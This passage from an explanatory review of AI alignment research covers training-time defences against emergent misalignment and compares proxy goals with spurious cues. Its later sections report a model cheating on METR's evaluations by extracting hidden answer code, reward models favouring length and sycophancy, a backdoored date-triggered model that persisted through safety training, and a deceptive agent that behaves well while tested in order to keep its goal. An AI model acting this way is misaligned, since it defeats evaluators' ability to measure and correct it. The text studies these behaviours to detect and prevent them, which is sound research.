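In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which applies the idea behind SHIFT during training. CAFT first finds candidate directions in the model's activations, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model then examines text that activates each direction and decides which concepts the task should not depend on. As in SHIFT, these judgements can be wrong.

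During fine-tuning, CAFT removes the chosen directions from the activations h on every pass through the network:

h → h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one. After training, the developer switches the projection off and runs the model normally.

A small example shows why the timing matters. A score is the weighted sum of a core feature, which is +1 or −1, and a cue feature, which is +3 or −3. In the fine-tuning data, the two features always have the same sign. Both weights start at zero, and training moves the score towards +10 when the features are positive and −10 when they are negative. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the weights settle at 1 for the core and 3 for the cue, which gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 when both features are positive.

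| Treatment | Score when the cues agree | Score when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −8 |
| Cue ablated after training | 1 | 1 |
| Cue ablated during training, then restored | 10 | 10 |

Ablating the cue after training leaves the core weight small, because the model could rely on the cue while it was learning. If the cue is zero throughout training, its weight receives no gradient and stays at zero, so the core weight has to grow to 10. Language models are more complicated, because they may express the same concept along other directions and may have used it for good reasons before fine-tuning.

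### Results on insecure code

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT's published results with those of their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers, and task performance is the share of coding answers that contain a vulnerability.

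| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning, so CAFT with PCA kept about 83% of the increase from fine-tuning. The conventionally fine-tuned model's low rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on filtering out incoherent answers. Without that filter, the rate was 59.1%.

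GRASP does not ask anyone to label a concept. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and examines the change this makes to each weight matrix. It finds the strongest single pattern in that change, uvᵀ, where v is the direction the pattern reads from and u the direction it writes to. It then discards this model and trains again, removing the pattern from every gradient g:

g → g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

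CAFT hides the concept from the model during training, while GRASP leaves it in place and prevents training from adding new dependence on it.

The method assumes that the unwanted concept pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many different ways. With enough data, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between uvᵀ and the unwanted concept's own pattern is at least

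1 − 2M/(A√r),

where A is the average strength of the concept's gradient, M the size of the average task gradient and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. If A is five times M and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If A equals M and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. GRASP therefore replaces labels with an assumption about which lesson is stronger and simpler, much as Just Train Twice does for image classifiers. A person may still have to check that the strongest pattern is not the task itself.

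### Ablation during and after training

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also directly compared different timings of ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the directions GRASP had found. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on subtly wrong medical advice. In the other, they fine-tuned it on financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right, then asked it about subjects such as immigration and gun control. Judges scored answers from 0 to 5, rating medical answers on how well they followed the style of the training data and financial answers on substance.

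| Method | Misaligned answers (medical data) | Medical score | Right-leaning answers (financial data) | Financial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

On the medical data, ablation after training removed most of the misalignment but also hurt performance on the task, as in the small example. The resulting model engaged with only a third of the medical questions and refused to answer 65 of the 800 general ones. Ablation during training preserved task performance but removed only half of the misalignment. The misalignment rates reflect small numbers of misaligned answers, since 0.5% of 800 is four.

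Ablation during training failed on the political data. The model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before fine-tuning, and ablation during training removed only about a tenth of the increase from fine-tuning, while ablation afterwards removed about 40%. The financial score was 1.69 before fine-tuning, so every fine-tuned version gave worse advice than the original model. Neither experiment faithfully replicates CAFT, because nobody chose the ablated directions by interpreting them.

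### Training finds another route

A model can also learn the unwanted concept in a different form. In a variant of GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took the direction from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. Misalignment on insecure code was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that methods of this kind tend to fail because they work against what the model would learn from the data. With GRASP itself, misalignment stayed at zero for three passes, so the outcome seems to depend on how well the blocked direction covers the concept.

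Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied this problem more closely in *BLOCK-EM*. They first fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice to make it misaligned, then looked for autoencoder features whose activation had changed. They kept 20 features that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. In a fresh round of fine-tuning, they added a penalty for each feature that normally rises with misalignment:

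max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's activation and z₀ its value in the original model. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse penalty. The model can thus go on using each feature as much as it did before.

Penalising the same 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six other kinds of harmful training data, none of which had been used to choose the features. Success on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

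With more training passes, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. The penalty acted at layer 20, so later layers might have learned to bypass it, but freezing those layers did not prevent the return. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model removed the misalignment. A new search at that layer then found more features that could control the misalignment, in addition to the twenty main ones already penalised, and penalising both sets kept it lower.

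BLOCK-EM also needs a misaligned model and questions that expose its misalignment. Someone therefore has to discover a side effect before BLOCK-EM can stop it from spreading to new training data.

### Supplying the trait instead of removing it

An alternative is to change the training prompts instead of the model's activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while an unrelated instruction did not help. Tan and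 colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

Preventive steering does the same thing inside the network. It uses a persona vector, a direction for a character trait that Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025. To obtain one, researchers ask a model the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" instruction and subtract the average activations:

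e = mean h(evil) − mean h(helpful).

During fine-tuning, the researchers add the vector e, scaled by α, to the activations. The vector already supplies the malice that would help the model fit the data, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. The researchers then remove the vector. Anthropic describes the technique as a variant of inoculation prompting.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They also tested a method that mixes in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, gave misaligned answers to general questions after one training run on each dataset.

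| Harmful training data | No protection | Preventive steering | Inoculation prompt | Selected harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.9% | 1.3% |

Preventive steering worked much better than the inoculation prompt here, but it was less selective. It also reduced misaligned answers to legal questions, which the model was supposed to learn, from 22.7% to 3.9%. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but preventive steering with the evil vector at the same strength lowered it to 38%. The inoculation prompt did no harm in that setting. Mixing in harmless examples let the model learn the narrow task on all four datasets, and Kaczér and colleagues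 consider it the best method overall.

The choice of prompt may partly explain the weak result for inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in models of similar size. But strong prompts are not always easy to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many prompts asking for misalignment fail to produce it, possibly because the model refuses.

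Inoculation can also leave a trait that some prompts still bring out. Tan and colleagues still got misaligned answers from their inoculated models by adding "You write insecure code" to the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which the prompts that best suppressed the trait also triggered it most strongly when they reappeared later. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to trigger the trait if it produces activations similar to those of the training prompt, and that similar wording only partly predicts this. A test that uses only ordinary questions could therefore greatly overstate how much of the trait a method has removed.

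### Forecasts from persona vectors and persona features

Persona vectors can also score training data before anyone fine-tunes on them. The score compares the training answers with the answers the original model would give to the same questions:

score = (mean h(training answers) − mean h(own answers)) · e/‖e‖.

If the training answers average 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answers average 0.5, the score is the difference, 2.5, which suggests that fine-tuning will make the model more malicious. This prediction requires neither the fine-tuned model nor examples of its failures. However, someone has to name the trait beforehand, and a vector for malice might not help predict that fine-tuning on financial advice will shift a model's politics.

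Wang and colleagues searched for the relevant traits with a sparse autoencoder of about 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's activation before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment. They tested the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most by adding each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm.

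The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. This is limited evidence that the feature can forecast misalignment, because they measured it after fine-tuning, when they could also have questioned the model directly, and they had used some of the same misaligned models to choose the feature.

In a second experiment, which comes closer to an early warning, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature had already risen at 5%. Later work on conditional misalignment suggests that this rise was not a false alarm, even though the models scored 0% on the tests at that level. In the later work, models trained on data with 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers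 when the prompt resembled the training context, for example by asking for an answer formatted as a Python string.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the features without knowing about the misalignment. When they looked only at the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 whose activation rose most. A person who read all 100 descriptions might well have noticed them. But when *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the analysis on other models, most of the features that changed were unrelated to alignment. In every model, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions rose, while those for refusal and empathy fell.

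An early warning would be valuable because the repair can be easy. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from the model that had learned to write insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, though it did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

### Length and flattery in reward models

Similar methods could prevent a language model from learning a bad trait. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learned from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. If the preferred answers are often longer or more flattering, the reward model may score answers higher for length or for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth).

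Two methods from 2026 use sparse features to reduce bias. *SteerRM* (2026) uses ready-made autoencoders to correct existing reward models, whereas earlier methods used sparse features to build new ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains its own autoencoder on the difference between the activations for the preferred and the rejected answer. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't specify which feature represents length, so *BiasReducer* ties selected features to length, sycophancy and confidence during training. It identifies the direction for "longer" by comparing longer and shorter versions of the same answer. This avoids much of the work of interpreting features, but the developer has to list the biases in advance.

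Other methods change the reward model's whole representation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its model's scores hardly changed with the length of mathematical answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested reward models on flattering but wrong answers and found that models trained with its method were less easily misled than those trained the standard way.

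Making a reward depend less on length can make it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered agreement with human preferences. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length is a core cue when a question needs a detailed answer and a spurious one when the extra words are padding, so removing a feature for length everywhere discards useful information.

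The paper also warns that correcting one bias can strengthen another. If a reward model rewards both length and flattery, a language model that can no longer earn reward by writing more may flatter more instead. Testing only for the corrected bias would not reveal this.

### Cues, traits and goals

Length counts as a cue because it is a property of the answer that the reward model receives as input. Malice and political slant are traits of the fine-tuned model, and they affect its answers to many questions, including ones unrelated to malice or politics.

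Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe this by treating an answer y to a question x as coming from one of several personas p:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) P(p | x).

Suppose a model's malicious persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time and its other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the probability of this persona from 0.1% to 10% on every question, harmful answers rise from 0.08% to 8%, even on subjects missing from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and testing their effect through interventions. The model acquires the trait much as it acquires a spurious cue, because the trait accompanies the task in every training example.

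There is much less evidence that these experiments removed a goal, because they mostly test single answers. About a tenth of Wang and colleagues' questions concern power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, but a model can describe seizing power without taking any steps towards it. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, found its way to the end of levels it had never seen. The features also had different effects, which looks more like a set of character traits than the pursuit of one outcome. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did increase them.

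## How a proxy goal differs from a spurious cue

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin and the Waterbirds network that mislabelled birds on the wrong background failed for much the same reason. In each case, two explanations of success fitted the training data about equally well, and the network learned to rely on the wrong one.

Shah and colleagues describe both failures with one model, in which training selects a function from inputs, such as photographs or game situations, to outputs, such as labels or actions. If several functions fit the training data, the one the network learns depends partly on which is easiest to learn and partly on chance. They write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". On this view, a network that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture has the goal of detecting snow.

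Researchers look inside classifiers for cues because two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations. By analogy, they could look inside agents for goals. Looking inside networks has revealed gender features in the biography classifier and the Pong agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle. The claim that this approach will also work for the goals of more capable agents is still only an argument.

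Shah and colleagues define a goal only in terms of behaviour, which makes the analogy easier to accept. Under their definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. Anyone who hopes to find a goal in the activations and remove it needs a stricter definition.

### What a goal would be inside a network

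*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines an agent as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent built from several learned models. One estimates the current state s. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts each state from the previous state and action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in each state. The agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and adjusts its plan to raise the total. If the reward model has learned to predict high reward for a particular outcome, that outcome is the agent's goal.

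Suppose an agent of this kind played CoinRun with a reward model that gave 9 points for standing at the end wall and 2 for touching a coin elsewhere. The agent would plan a route to the wall. A better transition model would help it avoid more enemies on the way, so it would reach the wrong place more reliably. Ngo and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why an improvement that reduces ordinary errors can make goal misgeneralization worse.

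The CoinRun and maze agents have no separate transition model to inspect. Their networks could still represent outcomes and plans implicitly in their weights and activations, but Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much existing agents do this. They cite a car-racing experiment in which networks trained only on reward learned to predict the results of their actions.

The CoinRun actor may not have needed any such predictions. A rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain why it went through the end wall every time. That behaviour counts as pursuing a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, but the rule contains no internally represented goal to find or remove.

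### Inputs and outcomes

A spurious cue is already in the input when a classifier makes its decision, so researchers can add or remove it and compare the classifier's answers. A goal concerns an outcome that has not happened yet. In a game where an agent is trained to reach a coin, for example, the coin may not be on the screen when the agent starts to move. To pursue the coin as a goal, the network has to combine what it sees with a prediction of what will happen and some way of valuing that outcome.

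An agent's actor and critic can disagree. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the critic assigned the highest value to the position beside the wall, but the actor continued past it. A feature for the wall would have described only the critic's proxy goal. Proxy goals therefore seem to differ in kind from spurious cues, although the evidence for this disagreement comes from one game.

Both a proxy goal and a spurious cue can be encoded in several features, so they differ in this respect only in degree. The maze agent tracked the cheese in 11 channels and probably elsewhere too, and gender in the biography classifier was spread over dozens of features.

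Timing matters more for agents, because rewards can be rare. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents therefore tend to learn proxies that occur more often than the reward itself. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent collected keys more often than it opened chests, which they suggest may be why it kept collecting keys it did not need. They did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, anyone forecasting a proxy goal should look for frequent steps towards the reward as well as simple visual features.

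### Errors that change what comes next

A classifier's wrong answer about one photograph normally has no effect on the next photograph, so we can treat each group's share of the data as fixed when forecasting the classifier's accuracy. But an agent's actions affect which situations it meets, so those shares depend on what the agent does.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, it always earned more by chopping faster, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the environment. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In another version, the trees could not grow back once all were gone, so the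 agent could never recover.

The agent's own competence caused this distribution shift, as it did in the experiment with apples and shields, where trained agents often destroyed all the monsters themselves. Small errors can also accumulate. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of doing something irreversible, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 87% over 200. A test on short episodes would greatly understate the risk in long ones.

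This is still a difference of degree, because classifiers can also change the data they later receive. A hospital that treats patients according to a classifier's output will produce different X-rays the following year.

An agent that searches for plans can also seek out the cases where its own constraints fail. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its learned concept of honesty wrongly accepts one dishonest plan in 1,000, and it considers 10,000 dishonest plans, about ten will pass. It will choose one of them if that plan earns more than any honest one. A classifier with the same error rate would make only occasional mistakes, because it does not choose its inputs. This looks like a difference in kind, but the argument is about future systems, and none of the CoinRun or maze experiments tested it.

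### What remains after an ablation

If a classifier relies on the background but also has a good bird feature, it can still use the bird feature after the background feature is ablated. An agent that has learned the wrong goal may have no correct goal to use instead.

Shah and colleagues give a simple example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It scores each flight as

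score = θ₁ × cost + θ₂ × number of stops + θ₃ × night,

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The user's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But in the training examples she always chose an expensive non-stop flight at night, because the alternatives had stops. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well, and the assistant happens to learn those.

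The table applies these weights to two new non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9.

| Weights | Day flight | Night flight |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own (−1, −5, −3) | −4 | −12 |
| Learned by the assistant (1, −5, 2) | 4 | 11 |
| Learned, with cost and night set to zero (0, −5, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Setting the two wrong weights to zero removes the preference for expensive night flights, but it doesn't create a preference for cheap day flights. The assistant still avoids stops but has no basis for choosing between these two flights.

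The CoinRun agent may be in a similar position. Trinh and colleagues suspected that its last activations did not represent the coin, in which case removing its tendency to go right would not make it go to the coin. The maze agent is a more promising case because it already goes to the cheese sometimes. But subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner, so nobody has shown that an ablation leaves it with the intended goal.

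The Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle as a spurious cue to where the ball was, not as a proxy goal. Removing the paddle from the agent's concepts repaired its play without requiring a change to its goal of returning the ball.

Some classifiers have the same limitation. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the core cue, a picture of a car or truck, by retraining the last layer when the picture always agreed with a simpler digit. Proxy goals and spurious cues therefore differ only in degree when it comes to whether an ablation leaves anything useful.

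It is harder to tell whether an ablation has worked on an agent. After Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature, their agent failed more often because it ran into buzzsaws, so it would also have reached the wall less often, although its goal was presumably the same. Shah and colleagues' definition of a capability suggests checking whether the edited agent can learn the intended task with a little further training, much faster than a new network could. If it can, it has kept its skills.

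### Why goals are harder to list than groups

Even ten yes-or-no attributes and two labels give only 2,048 groups, though many may be empty. Possible goals can seldom be listed this way. Langosco and colleagues could calculate the probability of goal-directed behaviour in their small grid because they assumed one possible goal for each accessible square. In the flight example, infinitely many combinations of weights fit the user's choices.

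Some of those combinations are equivalent in practice. For example, doubling every weight never changes which flight the assistant books. Only combinations that lead to different choices on new flights matter, and to find them all, a developer would have to imagine every relevant way the world might change. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned to book restaurant meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic and kept doing so when the user wanted video calls. Every training example came from a time without a pandemic, so nobody had any reason to record that fact.

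Developers of classifiers also overlook attributes, so this is another difference of degree. A further complication is that the maze agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was shorter, which Mini and colleagues found even after accounting for the number of steps. A group such as "cheese outside the corner" therefore contains many mazes where the agent succeeds and many where it fails. Ngo and colleagues expect that more capable agents could also have several goals, some intended and some not, which interact in new situations.

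### Representing a goal and pursuing it

An agent can represent an outcome without pursuing it. A capable agent might represent both the intended goal and the proxy, just as a language model might represent both what is true and what people believe.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigating grids given as text. They trained a small network to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. It labelled the true goal square as a goal 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as goals too. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even in 15 × 15 grids.

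Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's behaviour would change if they replaced some of its activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where they had read the goal's location had no effect. The model chose a different action only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything at the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different map, so we learn little from it about where or how the model uses the goal. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the link is causal.

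The model's behaviour is better evidence that it pursued the goal, since it usually reached it. But it also had a weaker tendency to move towards keys. In grids with a useless key, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A probe that found the goal's location would not have revealed the tendency towards keys.

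The maze agent shows more clearly that a network can represent a location without pursuing it. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in its cheese-tracking channels with those from a maze where the cheese was close to the top right corner, the agent went to that location. When the replacement activations came from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the location, even though the same channels represented it.

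A similar gap exists for cues, because a probe can read the background from a classifier that does not use it. Researchers can show that a classifier uses a cue by showing that changing the feature changes the output. That test is not enough to identify a goal. Changing a buzzsaw's represented location would also change the CoinRun agent's actions, because the agent avoids buzzsaws. Identifying a goal takes a different kind of evidence, which must show that the agent acts to bring the outcome about.

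One test would be to edit the agent's activations to move the coin's represented location, then block the usual route to it. If the agent finds another route to the new location, and does so again after further changes, it is probably pursuing the coin. The researchers would then do the same for the wall and see which the agent chooses when it can reach only one. They would also need to check that the agent can reach the coin when there is no competing goal, since otherwise its failure could be a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues ran a partial version of this test with a permeable wall, changing the environment but not the activations.

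### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can also pass a test without doing the intended task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

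| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

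Passing the tests and solving the task usually go together, as the wall and the coin did in CoinRun. The figures show how much it matters when they do not, but they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol pursues passing tests as a goal, since it may instead have learned a collection of tricks. If its training had rewarded similar cheating, the feedback would have been wrong, and Shah and colleagues would call this specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. METR's evaluation focused on what the model can do, so it was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

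### Can internal evidence stand alone?

METR could recognise the cheating because it was visible in the model's behaviour. A case based only on internal evidence might be much harder to make. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a probe for deception becomes more active when researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape, but the model does nothing wrong. According to the essay, this would probably not be convincing, even if the method behind the probe had strong support.

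Redwood Research does think internal evidence could help researchers find an input on which the model does something plainly harmful, or support one explanation of a harmful act over another. Such evidence might also be enough if it clearly predicted behaviour. But Redwood warns in the essay that with enough searching, researchers might be able to make any model look misaligned. The essay's main claim is a judgement about what people would find convincing, not an experimental result.

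The best reply is that people already act on internal signals once they have learned what those signals mean. A doctor may treat a patient who has abnormal electrical activity in the brain but no outward symptoms, because earlier patients with the same pattern became ill. Researchers could similarly link an internal signal to visible misbehaviour in today's models and then trust it in later ones.

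This reply still depends on behavioural evidence, though from other models. It also assumes that the link will hold in the new models, which is uncertain because Huang and colleagues' probe for errors became much less accurate when they changed only the currency in a question about prices. The bracket experiments are more encouraging, since the attention heads had some predictive value even for new training settings, but those networks were otherwise very similar.

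The dispute has little practical importance for most of the classifiers and game-playing agents, because their behavior can be tested directly. Someone who finds gender features in a biography classifier can write a few biographies of male nurses and see how it classifies them. In CoinRun, a developer can move the coin and see whether the agent still goes to it.

The difference between a proxy goal and a spurious cue becomes important if an agent behaves well because it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues argue that an agent with a long-term goal and enough knowledge of its situation could do this. Training would change an unwanted goal if the agent acted on it, so the agent could behave as its developers intend in order to keep the goal and pursue it later. A spurious cue could not produce this behaviour by itself, so the two differ in kind. The argument has only partial experimental support.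 Ngo and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to behave differently after a certain date often continued to do so despite safety training, but the researchers had deliberately introduced that behaviour.

METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A good record would then fit both a model with the intended goal and one that hides its goal, much as success on the original CoinRun levels fitted both seeking the coin and seeking the wall. In another essay, Redwood Research is unsure whether current assessment techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

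Internal evidence would be most valuable in that situation, but also hardest to confirm. A suspicious signal could still justify monitoring the model more closely and looking for situations where its behaviour would reveal its goal. On present evidence, the signal would not be enough to identify that goal.
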